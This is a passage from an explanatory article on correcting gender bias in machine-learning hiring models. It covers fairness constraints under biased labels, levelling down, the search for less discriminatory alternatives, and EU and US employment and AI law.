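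Equalized odds is harder to achieve. With these cut-offs, the employer selects 40% of unqualified women and 30% of unqualified men. To equalize these rates without changing the true positive rates, it could select every man who scores 80 and hold a lottery for men who score 60 or 40, giving each a two-thirds chance of selection. It would still select 160 qualified men, but 120 unqualified ones instead of 90. The lottery makes decisions about men as inaccurate as those about women. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this because it gives the employer a reason to collect information that better predicts women's performance.

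The adjustment also assumes the employer knows every applicant's true gender, as *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out. Suppose the employer guesses gender from names and misclassifies 10% of women and 10% of men. The misclassified women face the men's cut-off of 60, and the misclassified men face the women's cut-off of 40. The true positive rates become 77% for women and 81.5% for men, so a gap of 4.5 percentage points returns.

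The methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Training | Gender of past applicants | Gender of new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Retrain with an added term | Needed | Not needed |
| Reductions | Retrain repeatedly with new weights | Needed | Not needed |
| Adversarial training | Retrain alongside a second model | Needed | Not needed |
| Separate cut-offs | No retraining | Needed to set the cut-offs | Needed |

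Separate cut-offs suit an employer that buys a model it cannot retrain, but they treat applicants differently by gender. The next section covers the legal questions this raises.

### When a constraint on biased labels recovers the truth

In the harsher example, requiring equal true positive rates makes the model select all 200 qualified women, even though the constraint uses only the recruiters' labels:

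| | No constraint | Equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified women selected | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Qualified men selected | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Accuracy on recorded labels | 92% | 88% |
| Accuracy on true qualifications | 80% | 100% |

The constraint lowers accuracy on the recorded labels by 4 points and raises accuracy on the true labels by 20 points. An employer that looked only at the recorded labels would think the constraint had made the model worse.

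This works because the recruiters' mistakes were random. The 80 qualified women they marked "suitable" are a random sample of all 200 qualified women, so the model's true positive rate among the 80 is also its rate among the 200. The men's labels then lead the model to select everyone who is qualified. Selecting nobody would also equalize the rates, but it would get 280 recorded labels wrong instead of 120.

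Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved a general version of this result. They assume that the best possible rule selects the same share of each group, and that it is wrong about a random share η of people in each. Labelers then mark a random share ν of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative. If that group makes up a share r of the data, and mislabeling is the only bias, their conditions simplify to

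> 2 × r × ν × (1 − η) < 1 − 2 × η

When this holds, the most accurate model with equal true positive rates in the biased data is the best rule for the true labels. The employer does not need to know how many labels are wrong. In the harsher example, r is 0.5, ν is 0.6 and η is 0, so the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 1.

The result fails if the disadvantaged group is too large. If 900 of the 1,000 applicants were women and the recruiters missed the same share of qualified women, the left side would be 1.08. Selecting every qualified applicant would contradict 216 recorded labels, while rejecting everyone would contradict only 184, so the constrained model would reject all the applicants, including the men. The result also fails if the CVs are too uninformative. With equal numbers of women and men and 60% of qualified women missed, η must be below about 29%. If the disadvantaged group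 makes up at most a third of the data, any η below 25% is enough, however many positive labels are wrong, as long as some remain.

The theorem also covers data from which some of the disadvantaged group are missing, where reweighing can fail. In one of Blum and Stangl's examples, scaled to 400 women, 100 are qualified, but labelers mark half of those "unsuitable". Two-thirds of the 300 unqualified women are also missing from the data. That leaves 50 positive labels among 200 women, or 25%, the same as the true rate. The men's rate is also 25%, so reweighing changes nothing, and selecting all 100 qualified women produces the same training error as rejecting them all. Requiring equal true positive rates can still recover the right rule.

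In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved that in Blum and Stangl's setting the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extended the result to cases where some people are harder to judge than others. For arbitrary data, if the model can decline to decide uncertain cases, the constraint can recover the right decisions about the remaining people. They caution that these models of bias are too simple to represent real historical discrimination.

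### When it fails

#### The mistakes follow a pattern in the CVs

Suppose the 120 qualified women whom the recruiters rejected were exactly those with a career break. A model can match every recorded label by selecting the other 80 qualified women and the 200 qualified men. Its true positive rate by the recorded labels is then 100% for both groups, so it already satisfies the constraint, and adding the constraint changes nothing. The model still selects only 40% of all qualified women.

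Demographic parity would force a change, because the model selects 16% of women and 40% of men. But in the recorded labels, the 120 women with career breaks look no better than the 300 unqualified women, so the model may select unqualified women instead. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the health-care algorithm that used costs as its label. Equalizing selection rates does not undo the bias unless it changes the decisions that the bias affected.

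An employer can look for such patterns by re-labeling a sample of rejected women. If those found to be qualified have more career breaks than the qualified women the recruiters accepted, a fairness constraint based on the old labels will miss part of the bias.

#### The groups really differ

If the 120 women lacked a required license that the CVs do not mention, the recruiters' labels would be correct and the employer's files would look the same. The constraint would still make the model select all 200 women, but 120 of them could not do the job, so the 4-point loss of accuracy would be real. It might still be worth accepting, because without the constraint the model rejects all 80 women who do have the license.

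When labels are biased, different qualification rates between groups can also prevent training with a fairness constraint from finding the best rule. Suppose the best rule selects 20% of women and 40% of men, and is wrong about a random 10% of people in each group. By Blum and Stangl's formula, it selects 69% of the qualified women and 86% of the qualified men, so a constraint that requires these last two rates to be equal excludes it.

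The employer cannot tell which situation it is in from statistics on the model's results. Hardt and colleagues built two lending examples with identical data on labels, scores and group membership. In one, the most accurate score relies on a stand-in for the group, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it relies only on income, which directly determines whether people repay. Any measure based only on labels, scores and groups therefore gives the same result for both.

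#### The employer chooses the wrong measure

Equalized odds fails in the harsher example, even though the mistakes are random. A model that selects all the qualified women selects 120 of the 420 women marked "unsuitable", which gives an apparent false positive rate of 29% for women and zero for men. The most accurate way to equalize the rates is to select about 86 unqualified men as well. The model would then be 91% accurate on true qualifications, compared with 80% without any constraint and 100% with equal true positive rates.

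Demographic parity works in this example because selecting every qualified applicant means selecting 40% of each group. Blum and Stangl dismissed it as inadequate, but in their worked counterexample, people are missing from the data rather than mislabeled. If 100 of the 200 qualified women were missing from the files and all the labels were correct, 25% of the remaining women and 40% of the men would be qualified. To equalize selection rates with the least loss of accuracy, the model would select 60 unqualified women. Sharma and Deshpande worked out the conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best rule, and random mislabeling like that in the harsher example meets them.

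They also studied recurring bias, as when an employer repeatedly retrains on data that has passed through the same biased process. If each round removes some of the disadvantaged group's negative cases as well, a constraint can recover the best rule for only a limited number of rounds.

### Simulations and tests with known labels

Wick, Panda and Tristan tested these ideas by simulation in *Unlocking Fairness*. They created data in which both groups had the same rate of positive labels, added either label bias or selection bias (over- or underrepresenting some people), and trained models on the biased data. When they measured accuracy on the unbiased data, models trained for fairness could be more accurate than ordinary ones, so the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy disappeared.

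According to Favier and colleagues, the fairness constraints helped with label bias, but under selection bias only a semi-supervised model, which also learned from unlabeled data, still worked. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), reviewers criticize the assumption that the unlabeled data is fair and point out that every experiment used artificial data. An employer with a skewed applicant pool could not easily obtain fair unlabeled data.

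*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes a generator of artificial data that lets researchers add one kind of bias at a time and study how it relates to accuracy and fairness measures. Baumann and others introduced the generator in 2023. It separates historical bias, which comes from past inequality, from measurement bias, which comes from poor records. Either kind can affect the inputs or the labels. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses a simplified version to create datasets of 10,000 people and notes that the two kinds are mathematically equivalent for labels. Simulating one therefore also covers the other, but researchers cannot tell from the resulting labels which kind caused them. Baumann also found that a fairness constraint sometimes left some subgroups significantly worse off, so an employer that adds a constraint should then check subgroups such as older women.

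Results on real data with added errors are less encouraging than the theorems. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) reports a test on photographs of faces with two levels of added label bias. FairBatch, which narrows gaps by changing how often training draws on each group, did worse than ordinary training:

| Added bias | Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
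|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Ordinary training | 84.8% | 0.062 |
| 0.2 | FairBatch | 80.3% | 0.082 |
| 0.4 | Ordinary training | 77.0% | 0.252 |
| 0.4 | FairBatch | 72.1% | 0.254 |

Another existing method, FERM, did slightly better than ordinary training at the higher level of bias, with 78.0% accuracy and a gap of 0.225. The constrained models that Wang, Liu and Levy trained on Adult, described earlier, also kept a considerable gap unless the researchers corrected for the wrong labels. Those label errors affected both groups, whereas Blum and Stangl assume errors in only one group's labels.

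An employer can run its own test by comparing the constrained and unconstrained models on re-labeled applications. In the harsher example, a random sample of 50 women would include about 20 whose CVs look qualified. The constrained model would select all 20 and the unconstrained model none. If the recruiters were biased, careful reviewers would find all 20 qualified. If the rejected women lacked a license, reviewers who asked about it would find only about 8 qualified.

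## Choosing among the methods

Most studies report the cost of a correction as a loss of accuracy against the recorded labels. When those labels are biased, some or all of the measured loss may really be an improvement. In the original running example, the recruiters marked 60 of the 200 qualified women "unsuitable" and judged everyone else correctly:

| Model | Accuracy on the recruiters' labels | Accuracy on true qualifications |
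|---|---|---|
| Copies the recruiters | 100% | 94% |
| Selects exactly the qualified applicants | 94% | 100% |

An employer that switched from copying the recruiters to selecting the qualified applicants would measure a loss of 6 percentage points against the recruiters' labels, but would actually gain 6. If the 60 women lacked a required license, though, the recruiters' labels would be correct and the loss would be real.

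### Which accuracy losses are real

To find out, the employer needs better labels only for the people about whom the old and new models disagree. For everyone else, both models are right or both are wrong, so

> true change in accuracy = (changed decisions that are now right − changed decisions that are now wrong) / number of applicants

Here the models classify 60 women differently. If careful reviewers find that more than 30 of them were qualified, the new model is more accurate. Reviewing 60 applications is much less work than re-labeling all 1,000.

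*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) criticizes researchers for assuming that they can ignore label bias. It argues that if the labels reflect past unfairness, a measured trade-off between fairness and accuracy is really one between fairness and unfairness. Favier and colleagues also call the trade-off false. Both arguments apply only to the extent that the labels are biased.

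*ABCFair* (2024) used a dataset of school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels, and trained models on the biased labels with several fairness methods at different strengths. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so an employer that uses an ordinary benchmark to choose a method could choose a poor one. These results come from only one dataset, and few others have both kinds of labels.

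On the Adult income records, the corrections described earlier lowered accuracy by about 1.5 to 2.3 points. These losses are probably real if the aim is to predict income, because the labels record what people earned. They are weak evidence of how much accuracy would fall in hiring, where the label is usually someone's judgement.

Enforcing some fairness measures lowers accuracy even with perfect labels and a perfect model. In the nursing example, 50 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men were qualified. A model that selects equal shares of women and men must make at least 30 mistakes, by selecting unqualified men, rejecting qualified women or both, which lowers accuracy from 100% to at most 85%. Requiring equal true positive rates would not lower accuracy, because the perfect model already selects every qualified person.

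The increase in error also depends on whether the model may use gender in its decisions. In simulations, *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) compared rules that use each person's group with rules that do not. As the permitted gap shrank, the extra error grew sharply for the rules without group information and stayed fairly stable for the others. Without that information, a rule has to infer the group from other inputs, and errors in that inference lead to wrong decisions.

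Some studies report that a model can be made fairer by changing few of its decisions. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) adjusted the decisions of trained models on COMPAS and on a set of US income records. With few changes, they approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once. They describe the drop in accuracy as "near-oracle", meaning close to the smallest possible, but that may not be small. Their method also requires data on each person's group, which employers often cannot lawfully use.

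### Levelling down

A gap can close because the better-off group is served worse. In the earlier example of adjusted cut-offs, the employer had two ways to equalize the true positive rates, which a single cut-off of 60 left unequal:

| Cut-offs | Qualified women selected | Qualified men selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for everyone | 50% | 80% | 73% |
| 40 for women, 60 for men | 80% | 80% | 71% |
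| 60 for women, 80 for men | 50% | 50% | 73% |

A developer who asks for the most accurate model with equal true positive rates gets the one with the higher cut-off for men, which rejects 60 more qualified men and helps no women. The usual report gives only accuracy and the remaining gap, so it would make this look like a complete success with no drawbacks.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They trace it to fairness measures that require two rates to be equal without specifying how high they should be. Equalizing the rates with the least loss of accuracy usually means changing the decisions the model is least certain about, and both groups have such cases.

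Their main example is a system that misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can first flag more Black patients as high-risk, which finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, they can close it by flagging fewer white patients, but this leaves more cancers undiagnosed without helping Black patients.

Hiring is often different because the number of places is fixed. If an employer has 200 interview slots, inviting one more woman means inviting one fewer man. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that are not needed to help anyone else, so their objection does not apply here.

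#### How common it is

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360, on income and credit records. The rates fell for the better-off group but rose for the worse-off group, so some people gained. They also cite a computer vision study in which most methods lowered the average true positive rate for every group.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, found a different pattern in data arranged as tables. They tested eight methods with four types of model on eight combinations of dataset and attribute, which gave 256 comparisons. The selection rate of the worse-off group rose significantly in 64% of them and fell in 3%. That of the better-off group fell in 52% and rose in 7%. The average changes for four of the methods, in percentage points, were:

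| Method | Selection rate, better-off group | Selection rate, worse-off group | True positive rate, better-off group | True positive rate, worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | −4.3 | +3.6 | −5.8 | +5.5 |
| Adversarial training | −2.6 | +0.6 | −4.9 | +4.3 |
| Adjusting decisions for equalized odds | −2.4 | +4.4 | −4.3 | +2.5 |
| FairSMOTE (rebalances the data and removes suspect labels) | −2.6 | +4.9 | −3.5 | +8.1 |

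The gains and losses do not cancel exactly, though Chen and colleagues call the pattern zero-sum. FairSMOTE raised the worse-off group's true positive rate by more than twice as much as it lowered the other group's. Averages can also hide bad cases, such as the adversarial training on Adult described earlier, which closed the gap mainly by lowering the men's rate.

The study's "large" effects also need careful interpretation. Chen and colleagues call an effect large if it is consistent across repeated runs, even if it is small in percentage points. The FairMask method lowered the better-off group's selection rate by only 1.5 points on average, yet the decrease counted as large in 31% of tasks.

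#### How to prevent it

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend a minimum rate for every group instead of equality between groups. If the employer in the cut-off example required the model to select at least 80% of the qualified people in each group, it would have to lower the women's cut-off, which would reduce accuracy by 2 points.

Holding the total number of benefits constant can also help. Baumann simulated an advertising platform that had to show an important ad, such as one for a job, equally often to two groups. Under strong competition from other advertisers, the platform made the most money by showing the ad less often to the better-off group, so neither group benefited. When the platform had to keep the total number of showings constant, at least one group benefited.

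Chen and colleagues applied their best-performing method only to the worse-off group. This kept the better-off group's benefits and gave similar overall accuracy, but it requires treating people differently by group.

An employer should publish each group's selection rate and true positive rate before and after the correction, whatever method it uses, because the size of the gap alone doesn't show whether levelling down has occurred.

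### Instability, other groups and upkeep

A correction that works on one test set may fail on another. Suppose the employer in the running example holds back 300 of its 1,000 applicants for testing. About 60 of them are qualified women and 60 are qualified men. Even if a model truly selects 80% of each group, the measured gap will exceed 10 percentage points in about one test in six. So if a method appears to shrink the gap from 10 points to 4 on a single test set, the improvement may be due to chance.

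Chen and colleagues therefore repeated each experiment on 20 random divisions of the data. An employer can do the same, using identical divisions for every method, and report the range of results. However, the repetitions reuse the same people, so the test sets overlap, and ordinary significance tests on the 20 results overstate how well the findings would hold for next year's applicants.

Results can also depend on how the developer defines the groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes models trained on four datasets in which an attribute was misleadingly correlated with the label. When the correlation was absent from the test data, the AUC of ordinary models fell by 0.10 to 0.25. The benefit of two corrections, resampling and training for the worst-performing group, varied greatly with the subgroups the researchers chose. A method that fails with one grouping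 may work with another, so an employer has reason to try several before rejecting it.

Correcting for one attribute can harm people who differ in another. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which reducing bias related to one attribute increased bias related to others. An employer that corrects for gender should therefore compare results by age and ethnicity before and after the correction.

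Corrections by separate firms can interact as well. In an example from *Fairness under Competition* (2025), two lenders each reject 10% of creditworthy people in group A and 20% in group B. For group A, the lenders always reject the same people, perhaps because they buy predictions from the same company. For group B, their decisions agree less often, with a correlation of 0.375. The share of group B that both lenders reject is

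> 0.2² + 0.375 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.10

Both groups therefore have a 10% chance of being rejected by both lenders. Suppose each lender equalizes its own rates by tightening its cut-off for group A until it rejects 20% of that group, as it already does for group B. Both lenders now reject the same 20% of group A, but they still both reject only 10% of group B. Each lender looks fairer, but creditworthy people in group A are now twice as likely as those in group B to get no loan. The same could happen among employers that buy the same screening tool.

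Some methods also need more maintenance than others. Separate cut-offs are right only for the applicants the employer used to set them. In the cut-off example, if better information later gave women the same distribution of scores as men, a women's cut-off of 40 would select 95% of qualified women, compared with 80% of qualified men. A list of explicit criteria needs revision when the job changes. New labels are expensive at first, but the employer can use them to train and test every later model.

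### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes, so an employer may be able to reduce a gap between groups without losing accuracy. It can train many versions with different inputs, settings and random starting values, discard the clearly less accurate ones, and choose the remaining model with the smallest gap. In US law, a model that serves the same purpose with less disparate impact is called a less discriminatory alternative. Sharma reports that lenders already search for such models, and notes an argument that a firm need not adopt one that fails its business objective.

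The smallest measured gap among the versions is partly due to luck. If 20 versions all had a true gap of 10 points, and the measurement errors were independent with a standard deviation of 3 points, the smallest measured gap would average about 4 points. The employer should measure the chosen version's gap again on people not used in the search.

A search based only on accuracy and the gap can also choose levelling down. In the cut-off example, raising the men's cut-off closes the gap without reducing accuracy. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) uses a condition that would exclude some such models:

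> error for each group with the new model ≤ error for that group with the old model

This condition would still allow the higher cut-off for men if "error" meant the overall share of wrong decisions. The model would reject 60 more qualified men but also 60 more unqualified ones, so men's overall error would not change. The employer needs to apply the condition to the mistake that matters most to applicants, which here is the rejection of qualified people.

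Biased labels can make the search reject the best model. In the running example, an employer that accepts only "equally accurate" alternatives would discard the model that selects exactly the qualified applicants.

### European Union law

The EU's AI Act treats systems that screen job applicants as high-risk. *Article 10*, the European Commission's current text of the Act's rules on data, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure, which covers the difference between a label and its target. The article does not specify a fairness measure or an acceptable gap. Ceccon and colleagues criticize such rules for leaving developers to guess how much bias detection is enough.

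These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for hiring systems and others on the Act's list of sensitive uses. For high-risk systems that fall under product safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a listed system already on the market by December 2, 2027 will be subject to the duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. EU discrimination law applies in the meantime.

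The amendment also changed the rules on using sensitive data to look for bias. The original Act let only developers of high-risk systems do this. A new Article 4a extends the permission to organizations that use such systems and to developers and users of other AI. It imposes strict conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be good enough.
- The organization protects the data, for example by replacing names with codes, and controls who can see it.
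- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The ban on access by other parties could make it hard to use an outside auditor. The permission already applies, so developers can prepare before their duties begin. The article does not require organizations newly covered by it to test for bias.

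An employer testing for gender bias usually does not need this permission. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives extra protection to "special categories" of data. *Article 4a*, on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, lists these as data about race or ethnicity, political views, religion or philosophy, union membership, genes, health, and sex life or sexual orientation, along with biometric data used for identification. Gender and age are not on the list, but they are still personal data, so the employer needs an ordinary legal basis for collecting them and must tell applicants why it is doing so. A record of gender-affirming medical treatment, however, would count as health data.

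EU law also limits the choice of correction. Separate cut-offs for men and women treat a man less favorably than a woman with the same score, or the reverse, which fits the definition of direct discrimination. Correcting labels or adding a relevant input avoids this problem because the same rule then applies to everyone.

### United States law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US federal law on employment discrimination, is a serious obstacle to separate cut-offs. Since 1991 it has prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-off scores on employment-related tests because of sex or race. A court could well treat a model's score for a CV as the result of such a test.

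Reweighing and fairness penalties use gender only in training, and the finished model applies one rule to everyone. The legal position of these methods is less clear. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because they differed by race. An employer is probably safer if it changes a model before using it on real applicants and can give a job-related reason for the change.

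Voluntary measures have also become riskier. The EEOC has withdrawn its 1979 guidelines on when employers could take sex or race into account to address past discrimination. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

#### The federal retreat from disparate impact

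The Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). The Justice Department issued its opinion against the EEOC's guidelines in June 2026.

That opinion would also make less discriminatory alternatives harder to use in court. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the opinion presumes hiring criteria to be job-related and requires the person suing to identify an alternative that would serve the employer equally well. Biased labels make this hard to show, because a better model can look less accurate when measured against them. Former EEOC leaders dispute the opinion. According to the law firm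 Husch Blackwell, they argue that it relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined.

Law firms disagree about whom the opinion binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green says only the EEOC. Both say the opinion is not a court ruling, so applicants can still sue.

The retreat also affects measurement. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected in its regulatory agenda that the withdrawal of its employee selection guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, would take effect in January 2027. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to file reports on the makeup of their workforce. Employers that want to check their models should therefore keep their own data on gender.

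#### Mobley v. Workday

The leading case about hiring software concerns Workday, whose tools many employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The federal court in San Francisco rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be liable as an agent of its customers, because those employers may have delegated decisions about applicants to it. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) summarizes the ruling.

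In May 2025, the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for people aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a low bar at that stage. Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, although the California district court decided the opposite in 2017. The law firm Duane Morris stresses that a June 2026 decision on a motion to dismiss did not settle whether the tools discriminate.

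The case matters to both software vendors and employers. A vendor may be liable for decisions it makes on behalf of employers, and an employer does not escape liability by buying a tool. Contracts should therefore give the employer enough access to run its own paired tests and compare selection rates.

#### City and state laws

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tools have had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor groups candidates by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, then divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median.

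The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the running example could publish a ratio of 0.70 for women and keep using its model. The required audit also need not include true positive rates or a paired test, and without them it cannot distinguish biased labels from a real difference in qualifications.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intend it. It specifically bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, make an employer's efforts to test for bias relevant to discrimination claims and require employers to keep automated-decision data for four years. Employers that operate in these states therefore need to consider state law as well as the federal retreat.

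### Matching the method to the problem

Deck and colleagues found that research offers practitioners little consistent guidance on which technique to choose. The diagnosis is the best place to start. If an employer finds several problems, it should fix the labels first, because it needs trustworthy labels to judge whether any other correction has worked.

The table gives a first method for each problem. None of these methods uses an applicant's gender at the time of the decision. If errors remain unequal after the employer has tried better information and alternative models, the employer can consider, with legal advice, adding a fairness constraint in training.

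| Diagnosed problem | First method to try | Main assumption | Check that would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad label: the recorded answer understates one group's ability | Replace the label with a better measure, such as a work test scored without names | The new measure does not share the old bias | Among people with the same test result, women later do better at the job than men, or the reverse |
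| Strong proxy: the inputs reveal gender and pass on the bias in labels that the employer cannot replace | Score applications on explicit, job-related criteria | The criteria cover what the job requires and are not themselves biased | On a re-labeled sample, the new model is less accurate, or equally qualified women and men still get different scores |
| Missing input: gender stands in for a relevant fact that the model lacks | Add the fact and retrain the model | The fact is relevant and equally well recorded for women and men | The gap in the paired test remains after retraining |
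| Unequal errors: the labels are sound, but the model misses more qualified people in one group | Collect information that better predicts that group's performance, then search for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap | Better information exists, and the test sample is large enough to measure the gap | The gap returns on new applicants, or it closes only because the model rejects more qualified people in the other group |
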